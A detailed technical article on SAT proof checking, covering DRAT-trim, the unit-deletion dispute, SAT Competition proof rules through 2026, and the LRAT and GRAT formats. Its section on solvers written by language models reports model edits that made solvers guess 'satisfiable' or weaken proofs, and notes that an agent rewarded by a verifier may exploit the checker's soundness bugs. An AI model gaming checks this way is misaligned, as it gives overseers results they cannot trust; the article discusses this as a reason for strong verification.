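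DRAT-trim also uses a data structure from solvers. It picks two literals in each clause to watch and doesn't look at the clause until one of them becomes false. This works only if the other watched literal is true whenever one is false, a condition that Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe state in *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*. Otherwise the checker may overlook a propagation and reject a good lemma.

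**Core-first propagation** reduces the number of clauses that are marked. During a test, several clauses could often propagate next, and the checker can use any of them. DRAT-trim uses marked clauses as long as it can. It uses one unmarked clause only when no marked clause propagates, then returns to the marked ones. This makes a conflict more likely to depend on clauses that the checker already needs, so the checker can skip more lemmas later.

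Heule and colleagues introduced this technique in DRUP-trim and measured it in 2013. The solver Glucose 2.2 refuted 123 application problems from the 2009 competition within 900 seconds each, and DRUP-trim with core-first propagation checked all 123 proofs within the same limit. For the 80 easiest, checking took about as long as solving, and for the next 25 about twice as long. Core-first propagation was usually faster than plain propagation, but slower on some formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. PicoSAT, which recorded the antecedents of each clause while solving, refuted only 81 of the problems within the limit.

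According to the abstract of the ACL2 Seminar talk *DRAT-trim* (May 2014), checking a proof with DRAT-trim takes about as long as solving the problem and needs a similar amount of memory. This is a fair rule of thumb, with exceptions for very large proofs. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo cite the Schur Number Five problem, which concerns colouring whole numbers with five colours. Solving it took just over 14 years of processor time, and checking the proof took 20.5 years.

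### What is left after trimming

After the backward pass, DRAT-trim can write the unsatisfiable core to one file and the marked lemmas, as a shorter proof, to another. It can also add deletions to the proof. Because it works backwards, the step at which it first marks a clause is the last step in the proof that uses the clause, so it can insert a deletion right after that step.

Wetzler demonstrates this in *DRAT-trim* by adding two superfluous clauses, `-1 -2 -3` and `-1 2 -4`, to the eight-clause formula. DRAT-trim reports that the core contains 8 of the 10 clauses and all 3 lemmas, one of which is a RAT lemma. The trimmed formula is the original example. The input proof has only one deletion, and the output proof has five. For instance, the output proof deletes clauses 2, 5 and 7, which no later step uses, right after `-1`.

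A larger run, logged in *[SAT] UNSAT proofs* (2022), kept 8,499 of the formula's 32,270 clauses (about a quarter) and 156,638 of the proof's 244,611 lemmas (just under two thirds).

The core isn't necessarily minimal, so it may stay unsatisfiable even after a clause is removed. Tools that look for a minimal unsatisfiable subset use the core as a starting point. Heule and colleagues found that a second round of trimming usually shrinks it further, and Ubuntu's manual page for a 2024 version of *drat-trim* lists an option that repeats the check until nothing changes.

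Heule and colleagues modified PicoSAT to write DRUP proofs and compared its own cores with those from DRUP-trim. PicoSAT records antecedents as it solves, while DRUP-trim reconstructs them afterwards. DRUP-trim's cores were on average 11 percent smaller, and its clausal proofs 21 percent smaller. Its individual derivations were longer, though, because avoiding unmarked clauses can require using many marked ones instead. The total number of antecedents was four times as high on average, mostly because of a few outliers.

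All of this makes DRAT-trim fairly intricate, and nobody has proved it correct. For that reason, and because of defects reported in 2026, users who want more certainty use it to convert the proof to LRAT, then run a verified checker on the result.

### The dispute over unit deletions

DRAT-trim departs from the definition of DRAT in one respect. It ignores the deletion of a clause when exactly one of the clause's literals is true on the current stack and all the others are false. Such a clause is a unit clause in this context, even if it has many literals, and it may be the reason that its true literal is on the stack.

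Deleting a reason would complicate both passes. The checker would have to remove the literal it implied and might have to remove others derived from that literal, though some of these may still follow in another way. The stack would no longer grow steadily, so the backward pass couldn't restore earlier states by dropping literals from the top. The watched literals could also end up in a forbidden state. Heule writes that DRAT-trim ignores these deletions by design, which keeps the checker simpler and faster. He adds that deletions are meant to save time and that deleting unit clauses has the opposite effect.

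This is safe in the sense that matters most. A checker that ignores a deletion is really checking a different proof, one without that line. If the other proof passes, the formula is unsatisfiable. But the set of accepted proofs changes, and it changes in both directions. Rebola-Pardo and Biere distinguish *specified* DRAT, which follows the definition, from *operational* DRAT, which is what the checkers accept. They constructed a proof for each direction and confirmed the results with DRAT-trim and another checker, gratgen. The eight-clause example allows shorter ones:

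| Proof | Specified DRAT | Operational DRAT |
|---|---|---|
| `1 0`, `d 1 0`, `-1 0`, `2 0`, `0` | correct | incorrect |
| `-1 0`, `d -1 0`, `2 0`, `0` | incorrect | correct |

In the first proof, `-1` is RAT only because the proof has deleted `1`. A checker that ignores the deletion still has `1` in its list and rejects `-1`. The second proof becomes the valid three-lemma proof if the checker ignores the deletion. If the checker applies the deletion, `2` still passes as a RAT clause, but x2 alone propagates nothing, so the check of the empty clause fails.

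### How common the mismatch was

Real solvers routinely produced proofs like the second one. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo traced the cause to an early patch that added proof logging to MiniSat, a solver whose code many others reuse. MiniSat occasionally removes clauses that are already true. If it has the clauses x and (x ∨ y), it removes both from memory and logs two deletions, but it keeps x on its stack and continues to use it. The proof then includes the deletion of a clause that the solver still uses, and it works only because the checker ignores that deletion. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo couldn't determine whether solvers started writing such deletions because checkers ignored them, or the other way round.

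Rebola-Pardo and Biere first looked at the 1,857 proofs from the 2017 competition that DRAT-trim accepted. DRAT-trim ignored at least one deletion in 1,774 of them (95.5 percent) and more than a thousand in 814. The maximum for a single proof was 373,710. The two versions of DRAT could disagree on any proof with an ignored deletion, but ignoring a deletion often doesn't change the result. No checker for specified DRAT existed at the time, so the number of actual disagreements was unknown.

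Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe wrote a checker called rupee in 2018. When a proof deletes the clause that is the reason for a literal, rupee removes the literal and everything derived from it, then propagates again to recover what still follows. It records the old positions on the stack so that the backward pass can restore them. Under the specified rules, rupee rejected more than half of 44 proofs from four solvers, although DRAT-trim accepted them. None of the rejected proofs contained a RAT lemma, and none came from CaDiCaL, which has its own logging code. rupee was about ten times slower than DRAT-trim, but handling the deletions didn't cause this, since rupee was no slower with the specified rules than with the operational ones.

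A much larger sample gave even worse results. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo wrote a faster checker named rate and ran it on 3,605 proofs by solvers from the 2018 competition. It rejected 2,762, or 77 percent. That many rejections might well have come from a bug in rate, so they had it write a certificate for each one, which a separate program could check without any unit propagation.

The certificate contains a partial assignment that makes the failed lemma false and leaves every clause with either a true literal or at least two unassigned ones. Propagation can't continue from there, so the lemma isn't RUP. To rule out RAT as well, the certificate gives another such assignment for each possible pivot. For the second proof in the table above, setting only x2 to true is enough. All 2,762 certificates passed.

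### Patching the solvers

The mismatch didn't change any competition results, since the formulas behind the accepted proofs were unsatisfiable either way. It was mainly a nuisance for solver developers, because when DRAT-trim rejected a proof, it was hard to tell whether the cause was a bug in the solver, a bug in the checker or an ignored deletion.

Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo offered small patches for MiniSat and for MapleLCMDistChronoBT, which won the main track of the 2018 competition. One version keeps a clause while it is the reason for a literal. The other logs the literal as a unit clause before deleting the reason. The resulting proofs are correct under both sets of rules. The same fix would work for 30 of the 36 solvers in that competition, all 30 of them based on MiniSat. CryptoMiniSat needed more work, and the other five, including CaDiCaL and Lingeling, were unaffected.

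Other solver authors had little incentive to change their proofs, because the competition's checker already accepted them. Rebola-Pardo and Biere knew of no efforts to write proofs for specified DRAT, which is unsurprising when no tool could check them. The log from 2022 still contains DRAT-trim's warning that it ignored the deletion of the unit clause `-38`.

The patches also don't help when a solver needs the deletion to take effect. An inprocessing technique may derive an auxiliary lemma that happens to be a unit clause and delete it afterwards. The checker keeps the clause, and a later RAT lemma may fail because of it. A solver that reuses the names of discarded variables can run into the same problem. It deletes every clause that mentions x and then defines x afresh, but if x was on the stack, the checker still has some of the old clauses and may reject the new definition. The solver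 then has to use a new name for x in the proof and keep a table of which variable each name stands for.

Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo would rather change the checkers, and their measurements suggest that checking would still be acceptably fast. On the 842 proofs they used for timing, rate was somewhat faster than DRAT-trim overall. Honouring the deletions changed the checking time little on average and at worst doubled it.

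## Proofs as a condition of entry to the SAT Competition, 2013–2026

Solver authors wrote their proofs to suit DRAT-trim because the SAT Competition used it to check them. Since 2016, solvers in the competition's main track have had to supply a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer, as Bryant and colleagues recount. Proofs had been optional for about a decade before that, and the organisers have repeatedly changed the consequences of a failed proof since then.

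### From a side event to the main track

*Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) describes a Certified Unsat Track run by Van Gelder and modelled on one from 2007. The 2011 track was experimental and had no prizes or official ranking. Entrants could choose from several proof formats, though the organisers expected RUP to be the most popular. The main track required no proofs, and a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer there led to disqualification only if someone already knew the formula had a solution.

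In 2013, the competition required proofs in its certified tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. It still allowed several formats, but all the entrants chose one based on RUP, most often DRUP. According to SAT Competition, the organisers later dropped resolution proofs because nobody had shown interest in writing them for years.

From 2014, DRAT was the only accepted proof format. That year, solvers had to print the proof to standard output, along with their comments and the answer. Later rules require them to write the proof to a separate file called `proof.out`.

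### When a proof fails

By 2020, checking took two steps, as *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes. DRAT-trim checked the proof and converted it to LRAT, and the formally verified checker cake_lpr then checked the LRAT file. Solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula, and proof checking had 45,000. An answer earned points once DRAT-trim accepted its proof. In several cases cake_lpr then ran out of resources and could not confirm the result, but it never rejected a proof that DRAT-trim had accepted.

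The organisers evaluated 64 solver configurations for the main track that year. Eight had entered the No-Limits track, which was open to solvers without proofs or public source code. The organisers moved four more there because their proofs were invalid, and disqualified six for printing assignments that did not satisfy the formula, which left 46 in the main track.

The more awkward cases are those where the formula really is unsatisfiable but the proof is wrong or takes too long to check. Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2022), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2022*, acknowledged that the rules did not cover them properly. The organisers' treatment of these cases changed from one competition to the next:

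| Competition | Checker runs out of time | Checker rejects the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | answer counts as unsolved | solver moves to the No-Limits track |
| 2022 | answer counts as solved | answer counts as unsolved |
| 2023 | answer counts as unsolved | answer counts as unsolved |
| 2024 | answer counts as unsolved | solver is disqualified |

The organisers had planned to start disqualifying solvers for wrong proofs in 2023 but postponed this for a year. Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*, note that the competition had just introduced new checkers that were not yet mature. A checker could therefore have rejected a correct proof.

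The published grounds for disqualification are less consistent than the table suggests. The 2023 slides list an incorrect assignment and an "unsatisfiable" answer for a formula known to have a solution. In 2024, the grounds were an incorrect assignment and an incorrect proof. The 2025 slides by Codel and colleagues list the same two grounds as in 2023, without incorrect proofs. This was probably not a change of policy, because the 2025 slide repeats the 2023 wording exactly, including a grammatical mistake in the line about checker timeouts. The 2026 rules again list incorrect proofs.

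### A choice of checkers

Until 2022, a main-track solver could use only techniques that its authors could express in DRAT. The organisers then invited proposals for checkers that support more powerful proof systems, on the condition that the checkers were formally verified. Since 2023, entrants have chosen one of three options, each of which passes the proof through an unverified program before a verified one:

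| Option | Reads the solver's proof | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | dpr-trim, a descendant of DRAT-trim | cake_lpr |
| GRAT | gratgen | gratchk |
| VeriPB | veripb, which works with linear inequalities | CakePB |

The time limits remained at 5,000 seconds for the solver and 45,000 for the whole checking process.

Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, report no wrong certificates for satisfiable or unsatisfiable answers. Among the proof checkers, GRAT timed out twice on one formula, DPR 17 times on ten formulas, and VeriPB 25 times on 25 formulas. These figures don't show which checker is fastest, because the slides don't give the number of proofs each one received, and entrants with unusual techniques had most reason to choose VeriPB.

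By 2025, the competition had moved from a cluster with 128 GB of memory per solver to one with 30 GB, and several runs that year crashed when they had allocated only 20 GB. Parsing some huge formulas and checking some big proofs caused the crashes. Codel and colleagues left open whether to limit formula size or find more memory. They also asked whether to add a track that ranks solvers by combined solving and checking time. Under the existing rules, a solver gains nothing by writing a proof that is quick to check, as long as the checker finishes within its limit.

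### The rules for 2026

The call for the 2026 competition, dated 17 March (SAT Competition, 2026), again invited proof checkers as well as solvers and benchmarks. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, main-track solvers had 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory per formula and had to provide certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers.

To answer "unsatisfiable", a solver must print `s UNSATISFIABLE` and write the proof to `proof.out`. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists the same three options as before (DPR, GRAT and VeriPB) and links to the documentation of a verified checker for substitution redundancy, a more general rule than RAT. A solver that can't decide the formula must print `s UNKNOWN`.

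Entrants name their proof checker when they register. Under the SAT Competition rules, the organisers disqualify a solver if it gives a wrong answer or a wrong certificate. A proof counts as wrong if the entrant's chosen checker rejects it as incorrect. A disqualified solver can't win any award, and the results page marks it as disqualified. Entrants can't withdraw a solver after the deadline for final versions, even to avoid disqualification over a bug found late.

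The parallel and cloud tracks require an assignment for "satisfiable" answers but no proof for "unsatisfiable" ones. In 2021, Froleyks and colleagues wrote that proofs would be just as desirable there, but that nobody knew how to log them efficiently in a parallel solver. In 2022, the organisers reported "notable correctness issues with parallel solvers" and promised to enforce proofs "sooner than you think". They had not done so by 2026, although one version of Mallob, a solver for large clusters, that has been entered checks its own reasoning as it runs.

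Solvers whose techniques can't be logged yet may enter the Experimental Track. They get an award only if they outperform one of the top three main-track solvers.

*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the research group that develops Mallob, gives the main results. The main-track winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 formulas. Mallob won the parallel track with 300 and solved 301 in the cloud track, where it was the only entrant to qualify. The version with proof checking performed significantly worse.

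### Did compulsory proofs make solvers more reliable?

Bryant and colleagues write that solvers have become noticeably more reliable since 2016 and that wrong results are now rare, even on formulas nobody has tested before. Biere (2023), who develops Kissat and CaDiCaL, said in a talk that the results had become "much more trusted" once proofs were mandatory.

The competition's own figures are consistent with this view but can't establish it. Four main-track solvers produced invalid proofs in 2020 and none did in 2024, but the track was also much smaller in 2024, with 14 solvers and another seven in the No-Limits track. The parallel track, which never required proofs, is an imperfect comparison. Three of its 14 configurations gave wrong answers in 2020, but parallel solvers are harder to get right in any case, because threads can interfere with each other, and they also seem to get less testing.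 In 2024, the Amazon engineers who ran the parallel solvers for the competition complained that the submissions were of low quality and that they spent most of their effort debugging them by hand.

The improvement may also have other causes. Brummayer and colleagues found no wrong answers when they fuzzed the solvers from 2009, seven years before proofs became compulsory, so part of the improvement probably came earlier. Many entrants also share code. Of the 22 solvers in the 2025 main-track results plot, 14 have "Kissat" or "CaDiCaL" in their names, and a modified version of a well-tested solver starts out with few bugs.

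The rule clearly changed which errors the organisers can detect. The checker now tests each "unsatisfiable" answer in the main track separately, even when only one solver can handle the formula. Proofs don't help catch wrong "satisfiable" answers, which caused all six disqualifications in 2020, but those errors were always easy to catch.

### What the rule costs entrants

The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average solving time with unsolved formulas counted at twice the 5,000-second time limit. An answer whose proof can't be checked in time therefore scores 10,000 seconds, however quickly the solver found it. With 400 formulas, as in 2024, each proof that times out adds between 12.5 and 25 seconds to the solver's average. The second and third solvers in the main track that year were 26 seconds apart.

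Slow proof checking was the main reason BreakID-Kissat ranked low in the 2023 competition. The solver looks for symmetries in a formula and adds clauses that rule out equivalent cases, a technique that is difficult to justify in DRAT. It is 37th of 42 in the legend of the main results plot, which seems to list solvers roughly in order of success. The organisers also drew up a ranking that counted instances as solved even if the proof checker timed out. BreakID-Kissat came second in that ranking, and they gave it a special prize. A developer who looked only at the official ranking might well have concluded that symmetry breaking doesn't help.

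Three years later, satsuma-iter+kissat, a solver of the same kind, won the main track. Its "satsuma" component is a symmetry-breaking tool, and main-track rules required proofs of its "unsatisfiable" answers. So the rule held the technique back only temporarily. It also created an incentive to develop better proof systems, because solvers could now win prizes with techniques that could be logged and checked quickly.

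The requirement also did not confine solvers to ordinary clause learning. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, used a form of bounded variable addition, which DRAT can express. Balyo and colleagues noted that all the top solvers on unsatisfiable formulas that year went beyond resolution. The requirement is most likely to exclude techniques that are too new or too specialised for anyone to have worked out how to log them. It is hard to know how many such techniques developers have switched off or never tried, because the results cover only what was submitted.

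### Solvers written by language models

Compulsory proofs now help people check solvers rewritten by language models, a use the organisers could hardly have foreseen in 2013. A model can rewrite a solver much faster than a person can review the changes, but a checker can test the solver's answers without anyone reading its code.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, built a system called SATLUTION on this basis. It started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code, which came to tens of thousands of lines. Each new version then had to pass two stages of testing:

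- The system compiled the solver and ran it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious mistakes.
- It then ran the solver on a larger set of past competition formulas with known answers. A program checked the assignment for each "satisfiable" answer, and an external DRAT checker checked the proof for each "unsatisfiable" one.

A version failed if it gave a single wrong answer or invalid proof. Only versions that passed were tested for speed on 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, and the results guided the next cycle.

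Over the whole run, four versions failed because of wrong behaviour or invalid proofs, 11 crashed on some formulas, and nine were much slower than before. Yu and colleagues had also tried 20 cycles without their written rules, which, among other things, forbid guessing and require DRAT proofs. Seven of those cycles failed, and eight produced much slower solvers. Some changes made the solver stop early and predict that the formula was satisfiable, and others accidentally weakened its proofs. The checks on assignments and proofs caught both kinds of change, which would have looked like progress if speed were the only measure.

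The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas from the 2025 competition, none of which had been used in their development. On the same machines, the official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition's formulas. These tests are good evidence that the solvers are reliable, but not a guarantee, so anyone who uses one on a new formula still needs to check the proof it produces.

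*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) applies the check to each answer. Its agents write solvers for particular families of formulas. Under their instructions, a solver may answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" only with a certificate that the selected checker accepts; otherwise it must print `s UNKNOWN`.

The 2026 competition introduced awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers within each track. These solvers follow the same rules as the others, so they must produce proofs in the main track. According to 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), an AI-tuned solver also had to beat the best conventional solver to win. A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the parallel track's AI award for satisfiable formulas, for which a satisfying assignment is sufficient evidence.

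Generating proofs can be harder for a model than writing the solver. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent built an SMT solver, which handles formulas that contain more than true-or-false variables. On the one theory it supported, the solver solved nearly as many problems as the established solvers z3 and cvc5. Proof generation was the most difficult part, and the agent needed a lot of human guidance to produce proofs that the proof assistant Lean would accept. Proof generation still failed on some problems, which reduces the number of answers that can be checked but doesn't cause wrong answers to be accepted.

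A bug in the checker is more dangerous. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that an agent rewarded for passing a verifier has an incentive to find the verifier's bugs, and reports soundness defects in three proof checkers, including DRAT-trim. A human solver author is unlikely to stumble on such a defect and has no wish to exploit it, but an automated search that tries thousands of changes and keeps whatever scores best might exploit one without anyone noticing. A DRAT check by an unverified program is therefore a weaker safeguard for solvers produced this way than it was for solvers written by people.

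## LRAT: proofs with hints, 2016–2017

One defence against bugs in a checker is to prove the checker correct. Wetzler and colleagues did this in 2013 for a RAT checker, but their checker was far too slow for practical use. In *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and colleagues mention a proof that took DRAT-trim about 1.5 seconds and the verified checker about a week. The verified checker kept its clauses in lists, which it had to search from the beginning each time, and it didn't support deletions.

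Proving DRAT-trim itself correct would have been very hard. Its speed depends on watched literals, and Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, point out that such pointer structures don't carry over easily to the functional languages of most proof assistants. The program was also intricate, and Lammich, in *The GRAT Tool Chain*, reports finding several errors in it.

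Lammich found that unit propagation takes more than 90 percent of the time in DRAT checking, and that the slow part is finding the next clause that propagates. Confirming that a given clause propagates is easy. An untrusted program can therefore do the search and record the clauses it used, in order, as hints for a small verified program to follow. If a hint is wrong, the verified program rejects the proof, so errors in the search can't make it accept a refutation of a satisfiable formula. With hints, a verified checker took less than three seconds to check the proof that had taken a week.

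### GRIT

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues put this into practice with GRIT (Generalized Resolution Trace). GRIT is based on TraceCheck, whose lines already list the antecedents of each clause. GRIT also requires the antecedents to be in an order that unit propagation can follow, and it allows clauses to be deleted.

The TraceCheck line `9 2 4 0 1 6 7 0`, for example, derives the clause `2 4` from clauses 1, 6 and 7 of the eight-clause formula. That order doesn't work in GRIT. With x2 and x4 false, clause 1 (`1 2 -3`) still has two open literals, so nothing follows from it. Clause 7 has to come first because it makes x1 false. Clause 6 then makes x3 true, and this leaves clause 1 false. A correct GRIT line is

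`9 2 4 0 7 6 1 0`

A deletion line starts with 0 and lists clause numbers, so `0 6 7 0` removes clauses 6 and 7.

The format is so simple that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues could print a complete checker in 25 lines of Python. A GRIT file repeats the original clauses, and the Python program accepts any clause without antecedents as one of them. A separate check therefore has to compare these clauses with the actual formula. The verified checker makes this comparison itself.

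The GRIT measurements used 280 formulas from the 2015 and 2016 competitions that the solver Lingeling could refute. A checker written in C checked all 280 GRIT proofs in 14 minutes. DRAT-trim needed more than 30 hours for the corresponding DRAT proofs, although these were trimmed too. These times exclude the 78 hours that a modified version of DRAT-trim took to produce the hints. GRIT therefore makes the part that users have to trust small and fast, but it doesn't speed up the whole process.

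### The LRAT format

GRIT has no RAT steps, so it can't express everything that solvers log in DRAT. In 2017, Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, extended it to LRAT (Linear RAT). An LRAT file has two kinds of lines:

| Line | Contents |
|---|---|
| Addition | identifier of the new clause, its literals, `0`, hints, `0` |
| Deletion | an identifier, `d`, identifiers of the clauses to delete, `0` |

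The original clauses no longer appear in the file. They are numbered from 1 in the order they appear in the formula, and the lemmas continue the count. Deletion lines also start with a number, usually that of the preceding lemma, so that each deletion stays in the right place when a program sorts the file. Sorting is useful because a backward checker produces its steps in roughly the reverse of the order the next program needs.

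A positive hint is the number of a clause that propagates or is false. A negative hint, −i, starts the RAT check for clause i, which contains the negated pivot. The pivot is the first literal of the new clause, as in DRAT.

The three-lemma DRAT proof of the eight-clause example (`-1`, `2`, then the empty clause) looks like this in LRAT:

```
9 -1 0 -1 7 5 -6 7 2 -8 2 5 0
10 2 0 9 1 6 3 0
11 0 9 10 8 4 6 0
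```

In the first line, the `-1` before the 0 is the literal "not x1", and the `-1` after the 0 refers to clause 1.

### Following the hints

The last two lines are RUP steps, which are the simpler kind. The checker maintains a set N of literals that it takes to be false. At the start, N contains the literals of the new clause. For each hint i, the checker fetches clause i and removes the literals in N from it:

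- If no literal is left, clause i is false. This is the conflict the checker is looking for, and it accepts the new clause.
- If exactly one literal l is left, l must be true, so the checker adds ¬l to N.
- If two or more literals are left, the hint is wrong and the checker rejects the proof.

It also rejects a RUP step if the hints run out before a conflict. In the example, the hints work out as follows:

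| Line | Assumption | First hint | Second hint | Third hint | Fourth hint | Fifth hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | x2 is false | 9 makes x1 false | 1 makes x3 false | 6 makes x4 true | 3 is false | |
| 11 | none | 9 makes x1 false | 10 makes x2 true | 8 makes x4 false | 4 makes x3 false | 6 is false |

If line 10 listed clause 1 before clause 9, the checker would reject the line, because clause 1 has two open literals until clause 9 makes x1 false.

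Both lines list clause 9, although line 10 has already used it, because the checker starts every step with a fresh set N and keeps no stack of implied literals between steps. An LRAT checker can therefore delete a unit clause like any other, so the dispute over unit deletions does not arise.

A RAT step starts in the same way, with any positive hints before the first negative one. If these produce a conflict, the clause is RUP and the checker accepts it. Otherwise, the checker keeps the resulting set N and runs one test for each clause that contains the negated pivot. In the test for clause i, it adds the other literals of clause i to a copy of N and follows the positive hints after −i, which must end in a conflict.

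Line 9 has no positive hints at the beginning, so N contains only the literal `-1`, which means that x1 is true. Clauses 1, 6 and 8 contain x1, and the line has a group of hints for each:

| Hints | Assumption | First positive hint | Second positive hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-1 7 5` | x1 true, x2 false, x3 true | 7 makes x4 true | 5 is false |
| `-6 7 2` | x1 true, x3 and x4 false | 7 makes x2 true | 2 is false |
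| `-8 2 5` | x1, x2 and x4 true | 2 makes x3 true | 5 is false |

All three tests end in a conflict, so the checker accepts `-1` as clause 9.

In *Development of a Verified, Efficient Checker for SAT Proofs*, Kaufmann (2017) explains a longer line that uses every feature of the format. The line adds clause 820, `-59 -17 -58`, whose pivot is `-59`. The first four hints are positive, and the checker propagates with these clauses before any test, so the results hold for all the tests. The negative hint `-87` comes next, followed by six positive hints for the test against clause 87. The last two hints, `-163` and `-313`, have no positive hints after them because clauses 163 and 313 each contain a second literal that is already true, so assuming that literal to be false gives an immediate contradiction.

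### What the checker must still look for itself

For a RUP step, the checker never searches. It opens only the clauses that the line names, in the order given, and every hint either moves it forward or makes it reject the proof. A RAT step is different because an omission could be dangerous. Take a formula with the single clause `1`, which has an obvious solution, and this supposed refutation:

```
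2 -1 0 0
3 0 1 2 0
```

The first line adds `-1` as a RAT clause without any hints, as though no clause contained x1. A checker that relied only on the hints would have nothing to test and would accept the clause. The second line would then derive the empty clause from clauses 1 and 2.

The checker therefore has to search the whole current formula for the negated pivot. For each clause that contains it, the line must have a negative hint, or the clause must contain a second literal that is already true. Otherwise the checker rejects the proof. In the false refutation, it finds x1 in clause 1 but no hint `-1` after the 0, so it stops. LRAT lists the negative hints in increasing order of clause number, so the checker can compare them with the formula in a single pass.

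This scan makes RAT steps much slower to check. For a formula with m clauses of at most c literals and a proof line of length k, Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues show that a RUP step takes O(k (log m + c log c)) time. The bound for a RAT step is O(m k (log m + c log max(c, k))), which has an extra factor of m. If only the number of proof lines n grows, the bound for the whole proof is O(n² log n).

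Most proofs stay well below this bound because few of their steps are RAT. The developers chose CryptoMiniSat because it produced far more RAT steps than the other solvers, but even then only 3.3 million of 381 million lines needed RAT. Still, when Heule, Hunt and colleagues profiled an early version of their verified checker, it was spending 69 percent of its time looking up clauses, which they attributed to the scans through the formula.

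### Converting DRAT to LRAT

Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues expected that writing LRAT directly would take solvers a lot of time and memory and might require complicated code, so they instead added an option, `-L`, to DRAT-trim. With this option, the backward pass marks the clauses behind each conflict and also records their numbers in the order in which they propagated. CaDiCaL's developers, Biere among them, later showed that a solver can write LRAT directly.

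The resulting LRAT proof contains only the lemmas that DRAT-trim has marked. According to the slides *Certifying SAT Proofs*, backward checking can skip up to 99 percent of a proof's clauses, though it needs the entire proof in memory. If the solver logged an incorrect lemma that nothing depends on, the conversion drops it. A faulty DRAT proof can therefore become a valid LRAT proof, which is harmless because the verified checker tests only the LRAT proof against the formula.

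DRAT-trim's conversion to LRAT was not fully reliable. CryptoMiniSat refuted 241 formulas from the 2015 and 2016 competitions within 5,000 seconds each, and DRAT-trim had 20,000 seconds to convert each proof. It reported success on 225, ran out of time on 12, crashed on three and failed to verify one. The 225 LRAT files took up 250 GB in total. A verified checker then rejected 11 of them. The developers inspected the smallest of these by hand and found that they were invalid, so DRAT-trim had written bad proofs without reporting an error. The formulas may well have been unsatisfiable, but without the second check nobody would have noticed the errors. The problem seems to have gone by the 2020 competition, where no such rejections occurred.

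Conversion is also the slowest step on hard problems. Heule, Hunt and colleagues timed 89 problems from the 2016 competition, again with CryptoMiniSat. Solving, converting and checking took about equally long for problems that the solver finished within 20 seconds. On hard problems, conversion took about three times as long as solving, and the verified check took a third as long as solving. For one hard formula with a 5.6 GB proof, conversion took 20 minutes and the verified check just over four. They also defined CLRAT, a compressed version of the format whose files are about 40 percent of the original size.

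These ratios come from a solver with unusually many RAT steps and are probably worse than average. But *LRAT Proofs*, from the manual of another solver, Varisat, also describes the conversion as "often very time consuming". The verified check already takes so little time that a faster checker would hardly help, and the only large savings left are in finding the hints.

### GRAT

Lammich independently extended GRIT to RAT steps, and his format, GRAT, also came out in 2017. It records much the same information as LRAT but splits it into two files, one with the lemmas and one with the hints. The checker loads the lemmas into memory but reads the hints as it goes. Lammich made this change after the checker had run out of memory on some very large proofs. GRAT also records how often each literal serves as a pivot. The checker can use these counts to maintain lists of the clauses it will need for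 RAT steps, so it doesn't have to scan the whole formula each time.

The larger difference is that Lammich wrote a new program, gratgen, to produce the hints instead of using DRAT-trim. It keeps marked and unmarked clauses in separate watch lists, and when several RAT lemmas in a row have the same pivot, it collects the clauses for their tests only once. It can also divide the backward pass among several threads. Each thread has its own copy of the clauses and reserves a lemma before testing it, so that no two threads test the same lemma.

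Lammich compared total times, including the verified check, on 235 proofs from two solvers. With one thread, GRAT took 44 hours and LRAT took 93, while DRAT-trim took 72 without any verified check. GRAT's advantage over LRAT was much larger on CryptoMiniSat's proofs (17 hours against 51) than on Riss6's (26 against 42), which contained no RAT steps. With eight threads, GRAT's total fell to 21 hours, but gratgen then needed about seven times as much memory as DRAT-trim and ran out of memory on one proof. GRAT remains an option in the SAT Competition, but LRAT became the more common target for new tools. Lammich later wrote a verified LRAT checker, which he describes in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*.

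### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

The largest test of these formats was a proof that predates them by a few months. A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether all positive whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Ronald Graham had offered 100 dollars for the answer. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

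The encoding has one variable per number, which is true if the number is red. For each triple, the clause (x_a ∨ x_b ∨ x_c) prevents all three numbers from being blue, and (¬x_a ∨ ¬x_b ∨ ¬x_c) prevents them from all being red. A solution for 7,824 is easy to check, and the reason it can't be extended is easy to state once a solver has found it. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't be either colour. The hard part is proving that every valid colouring has this pattern.

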